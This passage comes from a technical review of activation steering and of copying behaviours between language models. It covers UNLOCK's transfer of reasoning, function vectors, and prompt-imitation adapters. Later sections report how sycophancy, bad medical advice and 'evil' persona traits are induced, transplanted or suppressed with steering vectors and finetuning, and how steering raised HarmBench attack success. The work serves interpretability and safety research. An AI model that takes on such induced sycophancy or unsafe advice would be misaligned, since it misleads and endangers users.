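In the first experiment, each donor supplied both versions itself, under two prompts. One asked only for the answer, in a fixed format, and the other also asked for reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step". The recipient saw only the first prompt, so any extra reasoning had to come from the direction. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions that each recipient answered correctly.

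| Recipient | Donor | Asked for the answer | Same prompt, with the direction | Asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 7B | 18.7 | 45.8 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
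| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen1.5 14B | 3.0 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

Most of the gains are large, and the answers changed in the expected way. When asked how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints on each of three days, Qwen1.5 14B answered 180. With the 7B model's direction, it multiplied all three numbers and got the correct answer, 540. Answers became longer across the models, and the longer answers were more often right.

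In the one row that crosses model families, Gemma 2 9B gained about as much from Qwen1.5 14B as from a smaller model in its own family. For that transfer, the states with the capability came from the post-trained version of Qwen1.5. The result fits the shared-representation arguments in the previous section, although OLMo 2 7B gained less from Qwen1.5 14B than from OLMo 2 1B.

UNLOCK is of little practical use for transferring reasoning behaviour. On GSM8K, asking the recipient to reason did better than UNLOCK's direction in 9 of the 12 transfers within a family. The two were closer on MATH, where Qwen1.5 14B reached 31.2% with the direction and 26.8% with the request. But the comparison favours the direction, because Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned it separately for each test and used one fixed wording for the request.

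Bad settings also produced odd behaviour. With k = 512, Qwen1.5 14B worked through an English word problem in Chinese, though it got the right answer. With k = 4 and a direction derived from only four questions, it wrote a line of arithmetic with no explanation.

### How far the method is label-free

UNLOCK computes the direction and the map from questions alone, but choosing its settings requires correct answers, even though Balasubramanian and colleagues call the method label-free. They scored the model's answers under different combinations of the number of questions n, the rank k, the strength α and the way of combining the differences, then kept whichever combination performed best. For one version of the mathematics experiments, they held back 32 questions from each test for this purpose. This is a modest amount of labelled data, but so few questions make the choice less reliable, since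 a single lucky answer raises the score by about three percentage points.

The search matters because the method is sensitive to its settings, as the scattered best values of k suggested. The researchers describe successful transfer as confined to local "pockets".

Some of the chosen ranks also raise doubts about how much the donor contributes. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, Gemma 2 9B rose from 21.0% to 74.3% with k = 1. At that rank the map keeps a single direction of the recipient's states, so m lies along that direction whatever v is. The direction comes entirely from the recipient's states on ordinary questions, and the donor supplies only one number per layer, which sets how far to move along it and which way. Sending a random donor vector through the same map would show how much that number matters. Vitenko ran this kind of control for VERS, but the UNLOCK results don't include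 one.

### Transferring mathematical post-training

In the second experiment, h⁺ comes from a post-trained donor and h⁻ from its base version. Every model now gets the prompt that asks for reasoning, so v should contain only what post-training adds beyond the effect of that prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated the directions twice, once from the few questions held back from each test and once from the larger MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage correct on AGIEval Math, a set of exam problems.

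| Recipient (base model) | Donor | Recipient alone | Direction from the same test | Direction from MATH | Post-trained recipient | Post-trained donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 53.6 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 52.3 | 58.9 | 49.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.2 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
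| Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 3B | 50.7 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | 33.1 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 62.0 |

In the headline result, shown in the first row, a direction from a 4B model raised the 14B base model's score to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of Qwen's own post-trained 14B model. But 67.8% is strangely low for that model, since the post-trained 4B donor, from the same family and with similar training, scored 75.6%.

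The set-up may explain this. All answers stopped at 4,096 tokens, and the questions came without the chat format that post-trained models expect. Post-trained Qwen3 models often write very long chains of thought, and one that runs out of tokens before giving its answer scores zero. Several other results look like the work of this limit:

- Qwen3 4B Thinking, a version meant for longer reasoning, scored 60.5%, well below the ordinary post-trained 4B model.
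- On OlympiadBench, a harder test, a 14B reasoning model from NVIDIA scored 9.1%, less than half the 20.0% of Qwen2.5 14B without post-training. A 7B model that NVIDIA had trained with a penalty on length scored 50.2%.
- On Minerva Math, the post-trained Qwen3 14B scored 27.9%, below its own base model's 34.7%.

The 67.8% score probably understates what the post-trained 14B model can do, though this is an inference because the appendix doesn't include a count of answers that hit the limit. The claim that UNLOCK beat post-training is therefore weak. The 10.2-point gain over the base model is better evidence, because the same limits applied before and after.

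Even that gain is unusual. The best direction closed about a quarter of the gap between Qwen2.5 14B and its post-trained version, a sixth for Ministral 3 8B and almost none for Gemma 3 12B. The average gains over four tests also depend on which data the directions were estimated from. Balasubramanian and colleagues report a gain of 6.4 points from Qwen3 4B to 14B with directions from MATH, but directions from the same test give a gain of only 1.8. From 14B to 4B, they report a gain of 4.3 points with directions from the same test, but directions from MATH give a loss of 0.5.

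The paper attributes the improvements to more coherent reasoning, fewer mathematical errors and, in smaller models, correctly formatted answers. Wrong answers from the unsteered models also contained many more repeated passages, so part of the improvement may come from the steered models no longer getting stuck in loops.

Their printed examples give mixed evidence that steering improves mathematics. One base model was asked which row of Pascal's triangle has a mean of 51.2. It found the correct formula, tried rows 10, 11 and 12, and never reached an answer. The steered model used the same formula, tried rows 6 to 9, and found that row 9 was right. Another example asked for the fourth root of 1,134,508,901, rounded to the nearest whole number. The base model worked out by hand that the root was between 183 and 184, but rounded it to 183. The steered model wrote that it was using a calculator,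 which it did not have, gave the root as 183.57 (it is about 183.53), and correctly rounded it to 184.

### Several habits in one direction

A single reasoning direction may combine habits that would work better as separate directions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found separate directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding one of these vectors increased the corresponding habit on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it reduced the habit. The paper tested each vector only in the model it came from.

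Work on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, has tried moving parts of reasoning behaviour between models. *L2V-CoT* (2025) took a direction for step-by-step reasoning from text-only models and reported an average improvement of 3.7% in vision-language models. *Viscot-steer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used separate vectors for zooming and reasoning. Its main donor, DeepEyes-7B, learned in post-training to zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. The first vector comes from removing the zooming instructions from the prompt, and the second from removing the reasoning instructions. The recipient gets the two vectors at different layers, the first only while it is marking out a region of the image and the second only while it is writing its reasoning.

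On V*, a test of small details in high-resolution images, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 86.39% unsteered, 88.48% with one combined vector and 92.67% with two separate vectors. When both vectors were applied all the time, the score fell to 85.34%. The reasoning vector alone reached 92.15%, so timing seems to matter more than having two vectors. Splitting the vector made almost no difference on MathVista, a test of mathematics with figures, where the model scored 66.9% with two vectors and 66.8% with one combined vector. The 92.67% on V* is also the best result from a search over pairs of layers on that same test, so it probably overstates the method's benefit.

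Both methods treat a vector's numbers as a signal and resample it to the recipient's length, much as audio software changes a recording's sampling rate, instead of fitting a converter. But the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary, so there's no obvious reason for the resampled vector to mean the same thing in an unrelated model. The lengths match between DeepEyes-7B and the model it was built on, and the problem doesn't arise. For the other recipients, a vector with its numbers shuffled would be a useful control.

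### Eliciting an ability or adding one

Balasubramanian and colleagues believe that UNLOCK only elicits abilities the recipient already has and can't add new ones, and they build this into what they call the Master Key Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a capability corresponds to a direction within a small subspace of each model's hidden states, and a linear map between those subspaces roughly carries one model's direction to the other's:

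P_R(v_R) ≈ f(P_D(v_D)).

P_D and P_R reduce each model's vectors to k numbers, and f is the linear map. Finding a linear map for just one capability means little, because one exists between any two non-zero vectors. It is meaningful when a single map is fitted without reference to the capability and must still work for it, as in UNLOCK. If the donor lacks the capability, there may be no direction to extract, and if the recipient lacks it, the direction has nothing to act on.

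The best evidence for elicitation is that Gemma 2 2B, which solved only 13.3% of GSM8K when asked to reason, supplied the direction that raised Gemma 2 9B's score to 60.1%. The small model can't have provided arithmetic that it couldn't do. The direction is also the same for every question, so it can't contain any particular answer. Elicitation would help explain why Command-V moved a reasoning habit but not knowledge.

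Armstrong and colleagues' method could in principle do more, because the donor's translated state differs for each question and might carry part of the solution. The best result for each pair of models ranged from 8.5% to 43.3% of the recipient's answers corrected, counting only GSM8K questions that the donor alone had answered correctly. But the recipient had only 100 tokens for each answer, so anything that made it give a number sooner could have counted as a correction.

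Balasubramanian and colleagues rely most on the comparison with prompting. Asking for reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's average score on three tests by 48.2 points and Gemma 2 2B's by about 2. The transferred directions raised them by 44.4 and 1.6 points. The directions seem to work on the same models as prompting does.

The paper also argues that transfer from small to large works better than the reverse, perhaps because a large model contains the mechanisms of a small one as well as others. The evidence is uneven. OLMo 2 13B gained 10.3 points on average from the 7B model, while the 7B model gained 15.2 from the 13B. In Qwen1.5 the gap is small, at 31.2 points for the larger recipient and 28.4 for the smaller. (The paper gives the second figure as 25.0, which doesn't match its table.) Gemma 2 shows the pattern clearly, but the pattern also appears there with prompting alone, so the cause may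 be the recipient's ability rather than the donor's size. Comparing donors for the same recipient separates these two explanations. OLMo 2 7B did better with the 1B donor than with the 13B, but Gemma 2 9B did better on GSM8K with Qwen1.5 14B than with Qwen1.5 7B.

The third argument concerns opening words. When steered with the direction, models began their answers in fewer ways, often with "To solve the" or "Step 1". *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from steering vectors trained in a base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. These vectors recovered much of the gain from full fine-tuning and transferred to other models in the same family. The vector at the last layer acted mainly on the first word of the answer and favoured words such as "To" and "Step". If most of a direction's benefit comes from a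 good opening, then starting the unsteered model's answer with "To solve the" should produce much of the gain, which would be easy to test.

The mathematics result is harder to explain this way. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability atomic if it is nearly as strong before post-training as after, and non-atomic if post-training improves it substantially. Transfer should work best for atomic capabilities. Mathematical reasoning in Qwen3 is non-atomic by this definition, since prompting didn't match post-training, yet it transferred fairly well. Step-by-step reasoning seems much simpler, but it transferred poorly to Gemma 2 2B. The researchers concede that their definitions don't fully explain the results, and suggest defining atomicity by how well a capability can be isolated in the hidden states.

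That change could make the claim circular. If the main sign that a capability can be isolated is that its direction transfers, then "atomic capabilities transfer" can't be false. The failures are also ambiguous. Gemma 3 12B barely improved, and the researchers infer that the base model lacked much of the ability. But the 4B donor's direction may have been poor, or the map may have lost it. Giving the 12B base model a direction from its own post-trained version, which requires no map, would help distinguish these explanations.

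The mathematics gains could still come from eliciting abilities the base model already has. A base model that gives the formula but tries the wrong rows of Pascal's triangle has most of what it needs to solve the problem, and one request to reason may not bring that out reliably. Balasubramanian and colleagues took only each model's single most likely answer, which can't distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it one time in five. Sampling many answers from the unsteered Qwen3 14B would show the difference. If it sometimes solved the problems that its single most likely answer got right only with the direction, the direction was making an existing ability more reliable. If it never solved them in hundreds of attempts, the case that the method only elicits existing abilities would be much weaker.

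## Where in a model a copied behaviour is encoded

If a transferred direction mostly brings out an ability the recipient already has, where in the recipient is that ability encoded? "Where" can mean three different things, and successful steering settles only one of them. If a steering vector works at layer 16, that does not necessarily mean the behaviour is encoded at layer 16, along that vector.

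### Reading, triggering and computing

Researchers can read a behaviour at a layer if a probe on that layer's hidden states predicts whether the model will show it. They can trigger it there if changing those hidden states makes the model show it. The layer computes all or part of the behaviour if its operations help produce it when nobody intervenes.

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, (x, y, z). The first is 1 if the user has stated an opinion and 0 otherwise. The second is a copy of the first that no later layer uses, and the third is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The later layers make the model flatter the user whenever x + z is at least 1. A probe can predict flattery perfectly from either x or y, but adding (0, 1, 0) to the hidden state has no effect. Adding (0, 0, 1) makes the model flatter everyone, although z doesn't contribute to flattery on ordinary prompts. The layer that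 first computed x may also be much earlier in the model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats steering as a causal test for probes. If pushing activations along a probe's direction consistently changes the behaviour, the representation probably influences it. In the toy model, this test correctly rejects y. But pushing along z also changes the behaviour. A successful push therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not whether the model normally uses it or which layers produce the behaviour.

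In real models, being able to detect a behaviour in the activations is an unreliable guide to whether steering can trigger it. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the examples with and without a behaviour were and how well steering worked. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the hidden states of an earlier layer, helped to predict which layers and concepts would respond to steering in five models. The logit lens probably does better because it measures how a direction affects the output, whereas a probe can use information that the model ignores.

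The layer where a probe best detects a behaviour can also differ from the layers that compute it. In an exploratory forum study from 2026, a probe detected sycophancy most clearly at layer 21 of a 28-layer model. The study then damaged one component at a time and compared the loss of sycophancy with the loss of performance on unrelated science questions. The components that mattered most for sycophancy were the attention steps in layers 12, 13, 14 and 16 and the feed-forward steps in layers 14 and 18.

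### Transplanting the natural activation

One explanation of steering is that the steering vector recreates the state the model would reach if it were doing the task naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors. An attention step has several heads that work in parallel. A function vector is the average output of a few influential heads while the model does a task.

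The experiment used two cases in which steering worked well: putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5 7B, and translating English words into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. A shuffled version of the prompt gave each example word another word's answer, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The intervention had to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt.

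As a reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every layer after it. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a fraction of the increase in the reference case.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
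|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the steering vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Steering vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
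| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Transplanting the natural state at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they stopped working when the researchers shortened them to the natural length. The vectors therefore did not recreate the model's natural state at that layer.

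In Llama, only the vector for the right task helped, but in Qwen a control vector for another task did at least as well. The right and wrong answers in each comparison came from the same set, so the wrong answer in Qwen was also a past-tense verb. A vector might therefore have helped just by weakening the influence of the misleading examples.

Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting task state, its effect would have survived the subtraction. The effect mostly disappeared unless they subtracted the vector as late as layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, where unrelated directions also affected the answers.

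The failed transplant supports only a narrow conclusion because it replaced just the last token's state at an early layer (7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama). Later layers could still draw on the shuffled examples through attention. The heads that supplied the vectors also sit in later layers, and the natural state at layer 7 may contain little about the task because the model has not yet inferred it. Transplanting the natural state from a later layer might have a much larger effect.

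Still, the result matters for copying because steering vectors moved between models can also be very long, as in VERS. When such a vector works in the recipient, it may act through a state the recipient never reaches by itself.

### An edit that the model goes on to use

Shih and colleagues also built a case in which editing a hidden state does change the information the model uses in its computation. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they edited the layer 12 hidden state to represent the opposite value, without changing the written text.

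The next move then tests whether the model uses the edited value. Suppose the model has written 1 and the edit changes the internal value to 0. A model that uses the edited value should write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if the move leaves it alone. An edit that only favoured the answer "1" would produce 1 in both cases.

The model's next answer followed the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the answers changed to match. When they transplanted a state from another run in which the next answer had been different, the model followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time, so it was not just repeating that run's answer. Mistral 7B gave similar results. The edit worked only in models that had learned to write out the intermediate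 states. It did no better than chance in models trained on the same problems with only the final answers.

A function vector for the first set of rules produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% from the direct edit. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. Judged by success rates alone, the two interventions look alike, although one writes a value that the model goes on to use and the other mostly pushes elsewhere. (Later layers might convert the second push into the first kind of state, which the measurement can't exclude.)

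This sort of test would be valuable for copied behaviours, but it needs a known rule for what should happen next, and sycophancy has none. The nearest equivalent might be to apply a copied vector, then change the user's stated opinion and see whether the model flatters the new opinion or just repeats a stock phrase of agreement.

### What a prompt changes at each token

A prompt is the ordinary way to bring out a behaviour, so its effect on the hidden states gives a standard to compare steering with. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, presented at ICML 2026, had a model answer questions under an instruction such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the hidden states at each token:

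Δᵢ = (state at token i with the instruction) − (state at token i without it).

Δ varied greatly from token to token, whereas adding one steering vector everywhere assumes that it is constant. The instruction had strong effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from the behaviour, but hardly any effect on many other tokens.

The effect was also spread across layers. Heyman and Vandeputte separated each layer's contribution from the running total. Some layers contributed at many token positions, while layers between them added almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question. The total began to level off near the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, that layer was the last one with a large contribution or the one after it. Steering may therefore work best where the model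 has just finished building up the effect of an instruction over several layers.

They then trained a simple imitation of the prompt:

h' = h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b).

The direction z is fixed, but its strength λ depends on the current hidden state. For example, with w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the strength is 3 for the state (5, 1) and 0 for the state (1, 4). This is a DiReFT adapter with r = 1, except that the strength can't be negative. Training adjusts z, w and b to bring the hidden states at one layer, or at all layers, close to those that the prompt produces.

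The table shows how strongly answers expressed sycophancy and two other traits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each method ran at the strength that made its answers about as coherent as those from the prompt.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation with varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
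| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying a vector's strength from token to token helps. Using all the layers helps more, and constant vectors then do nearly as well as varying ones. Heyman and Vandeputte think later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the relevant tokens.

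They also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's changes inside the model, dividing the size of the error by the size of the prompt's change. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they acted and below 1 in later layers, which partly corrected the error. From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer imitation matched a prompt's effect more closely than another prompt asking for the same trait did.

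That last comparison makes the imitation look somewhat better than it is. Training used five different instructions for each trait, so the imitation could learn their average effect. If one instruction shifts a number by 1 and another shifts it by 3, the two shifts differ by 2, but their average differs from each by only 1.

The imitation was less successful with instructions about format, such as how to lay out an answer. On these, Gemma 2 9B reached 85.7% with a prompt and at most 71.9% with the imitation. A trained constant vector at one layer reached only 13.4%, barely above the unsteered model's 11.4%. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly reduced the error in the hidden states, which suggests that one direction per layer can't represent what the prompt does. Part of the gap arises because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a fixed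 direction can't represent a number that changes between prompts. When Heyman and Vandeputte left those instructions out, the all-layer imitation trained to reproduce the answers themselves did better than prompting in three of four models.

### What finetuning changes on unrelated text

Finetuning changes a model's weights, so it can alter hidden states even when a prompt is unrelated to what the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 samples of web text, both before and after finetuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the original and finetuned models' hidden states at the middle layer. These averages were enough to identify the subject of the finetuning.

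The researchers interpreted each average difference in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also added it to the finetuned model as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the recorded words included "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about cake.

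In a test of how informative the activation results were, an agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and the rest had learned harmful advice, a word-guessing game or a fondness for cats. The agent identified the broad subject in 82% of cases using only the activation results, and in 91% when it could also ask the models five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions.

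Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. They tested this by resetting the finetuned model's states to the original model's values only along the average difference. All three models they tried then predicted their finetuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Resetting along differences between randomly chosen states had almost no effect, except in the third model, Gemma 3 1B, where any such replacement was disruptive.

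Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed much of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents clearly reduced it, and with equal amounts the agent no longer did well. The false facts also became weaker in the Llama model, but much less so in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can keep what it learned without the strong, constant signal that made the subject easy to read.

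Information can remain in a model even when the signal in the averages is weaker. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' logits on ordinary text and counted which tokens finetuning had most often boosted. This found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did, even when there was twice as much ordinary text as finetuning text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the usual tool for reading middle layers directly has a weakness, because it assumes that a direction there already means what it would mean at the output. The paper's alternative multiplies the activation difference by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final hidden state.

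Broad post-training for chat left little or no readable trace. The narrow models are therefore a poor guide to how cleanly one direction captures ordinary post-training. This may partly explain why UNLOCK's directions, which came from comparing base and post-trained models, gave such uneven results.

### Pasting activations into 17 heads

The forum study also examined a version of Qwen2.5 7B finetuned to give bad medical advice. It ran the original and finetuned models on the same prompts and replaced the outputs of selected components in the finetuned model with those from the original. The two models differ only by an adapter, so the study didn't need a converter.

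The study divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward steps. It ranked these components by how much the adapter had changed them, then tested the top 200 one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions. It then built a set, keeping a component only if it made the answers safer without changing the score on science questions too much. The final set was 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

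The main test used 36 medical questions that were not used in the search. A language model rated the written answers without being shown which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Finetuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Original's activations in 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
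| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Removing a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Putting three example answers in the prompt worked surprisingly well, and much better than removing a direction. The paste gave four more safe answers than this baseline, which could be chance. It also gave 1 unsafe answer, compared with the baseline's 9, and that difference is less likely to be chance.

This result does not show that the bad advice is stored in those 17 heads. According to the study, the finetuning changed the feed-forward steps, yet the search selected only attention heads. If training did not change the heads' own weights, the heads were passing on a change made elsewhere, and the paste blocked its route to the output. The original model also supplied new values for every prompt, and these could carry much of its own safe answer. In that respect, the paste resembles the reference patch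 in the work by Shih and colleagues, which repeatedly restored the natural state over many layers.

The study also used one random seed and no medical experts, and the method needs both models in memory. On the multiple-choice questions, the 17 heads improved the safety margin by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 components chosen at random. But the heads also moved the unrelated science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so part of the gain may come from something broader than better medical advice. The written-answer test had no random set for comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar procedure raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model, but only after the study loosened a limit tuned on Qwen.

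The study also tried to make the original Qwen model give bad advice by adding a single direction to it. This reduced the margin between safe and unsafe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same length reduced it only to 19.9. But when the model wrote its own answers to 15 questions, only 2 were unsafe, compared with 1 for the random direction. The transfer results of Bello and colleagues should therefore be treated with caution, because their main measurements were differences between the logits of two fixed answers.

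The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once, and found no feature specific to the finetuned model. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that whether a crosscoder finds features belonging to only one model depends partly on how its training penalises them, and that one version of the penalty produced none.

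### One direction, a band of layers or a distributed encoding

The case for a single direction is strongest for triggering a behaviour, but even then it depends on which behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the activation differences between paired examples point in similar directions. When they point in different directions, their average describes each of them poorly. Checking this agreement in the donor model would take little compute and could help decide whether a behaviour is worth trying to copy as a vector.

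A behaviour that depends on one direction can still involve a computation spread across the model. In the state-tracking models, changing one direction was enough to change the bit under the first set of rules, and changing two was enough under the second. Shih and colleagues then looked for the attention connections through which the model used the bit to work out the next state. Under the first set of rules, blocking one connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the second, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking four that they had chosen before the main tests removed about 69%.

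Several results suggest that copied behaviour is encoded in a band of layers around the middle of the network. The 17 heads lie in such a band, and *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) found a similar one in Llama 3.2 1B. The study replaced the base model's hidden states with those of the instruction-tuned version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model towards the answer people preferred in each of 80 pairs. The middle layers had the largest effect, and the early and late layers had little. At layer 9, four directions taken from the tuned model's states reproduced nearly all of the effect.

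This is stronger evidence about where the behaviour can be triggered than about where the model computes it, because a middle layer's hidden state already contains everything the earlier layers added. The details are also doubtful. Chaudhury singles out layer 8 because a regression gave it the only non-zero coefficient, but that coefficient is negative, so larger differences between the models at layer 8 went with smaller gains. The paper also gives the share of variation in the four directions as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the second figure is right, it is unsurprising that the four directions were enough.

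The evidence suggests that the computation behind a copied behaviour is distributed, though mostly concentrated in part of the network. Prompts act through several layers, and removing one direction corrected far less of the bad medical advice than restoring 17 attention heads did. Nobody has shown that those heads are the only set that would work, so the computation could be more widely spread.

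Fairly crude transfer methods can succeed, possibly because a converted vector only has to reach a layer from which later layers can still respond, rather than the exact component that computes the behaviour in the recipient. If many neighbouring layers meet this condition, pairing layers by relative depth will often be close enough. MATCHA's learned maps, which link each layer to a band of others, are consistent with this explanation.

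Researchers don't yet know whether a copied vector produces a behaviour through the same components the recipient uses when prompted for it. They could test this by identifying the attention heads the recipient needs to respond to such a prompt, switching them off, and applying the copied vector. If the vector failed, but still worked after equally damaging changes to other heads, it would be acting through the same components as the prompt. If it worked with the identified heads switched off, the recipient would be producing the behaviour by another route.

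## Whether personality traits and misalignment can be copied

The transfers described so far mostly moved narrow habits, such as refusing, reasoning before answering or skipping a check. A disposition shows across many situations, so a higher score on the task that supplied the vector isn't enough to show that it was copied. The recipient should also show the trait in situations that the experimenters didn't use to build the vector or fit the converter, and about as often as the donor does. Its unrelated abilities should stay intact, or the apparent trait may be a side effect of general damage.

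### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual tool for this, the persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait built from a written description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A model answers 20 questions under five wordings of an instruction to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each remaining answer, then take the usual difference of means.

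Averaging over answer tokens may not be the best choice, since Ye and colleagues had more success with the last token of the prompt.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B. They tested the traits on 20 questions that they had not used to extract the vectors. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the finished, post-trained model. Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

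Moving a vector from an early checkpoint to the finished model is a simple kind of copying that needs no converter, because both checkpoints use the same coordinates. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but they still worked. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.3 is well above chance, though far from a match. A converted vector might therefore work even if it points well away from the recipient model's own vector.

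### Limiting a trait during training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to control finetuning. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises two of these uses. One is to screen training data before finetuning by measuring how far the hidden states for its answers lie along the trait's direction (their projection onto the vector). This lets developers spot data that is likely to push a model towards the trait.

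The other use, preventative steering, adds the vector to the hidden states during finetuning and removes it afterwards, which keeps the weights from learning the trait. Suppose a model's states normally sit at 2 along the sycophancy direction and matching the training answers requires 5. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they add the missing 3. If the researchers add 3 themselves, the weights don't have to add anything, and the states return to 2 when the vector is removed. If the researchers subtracted 3 during training instead, the states would start at −1, the weights would have to add 6, and the finished model would sit at 8 once the subtraction stopped.

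In a follow-up, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else it changes. They finetuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), which raised trait expression from 4–34% to at least 89%. They then repeated the finetuning with the vector added at different strengths. The table shows the results at the greatest strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the model complied with.

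| Trait and model | Trait expression with steering | Attack success, without steering → with it |
|---|---|---|
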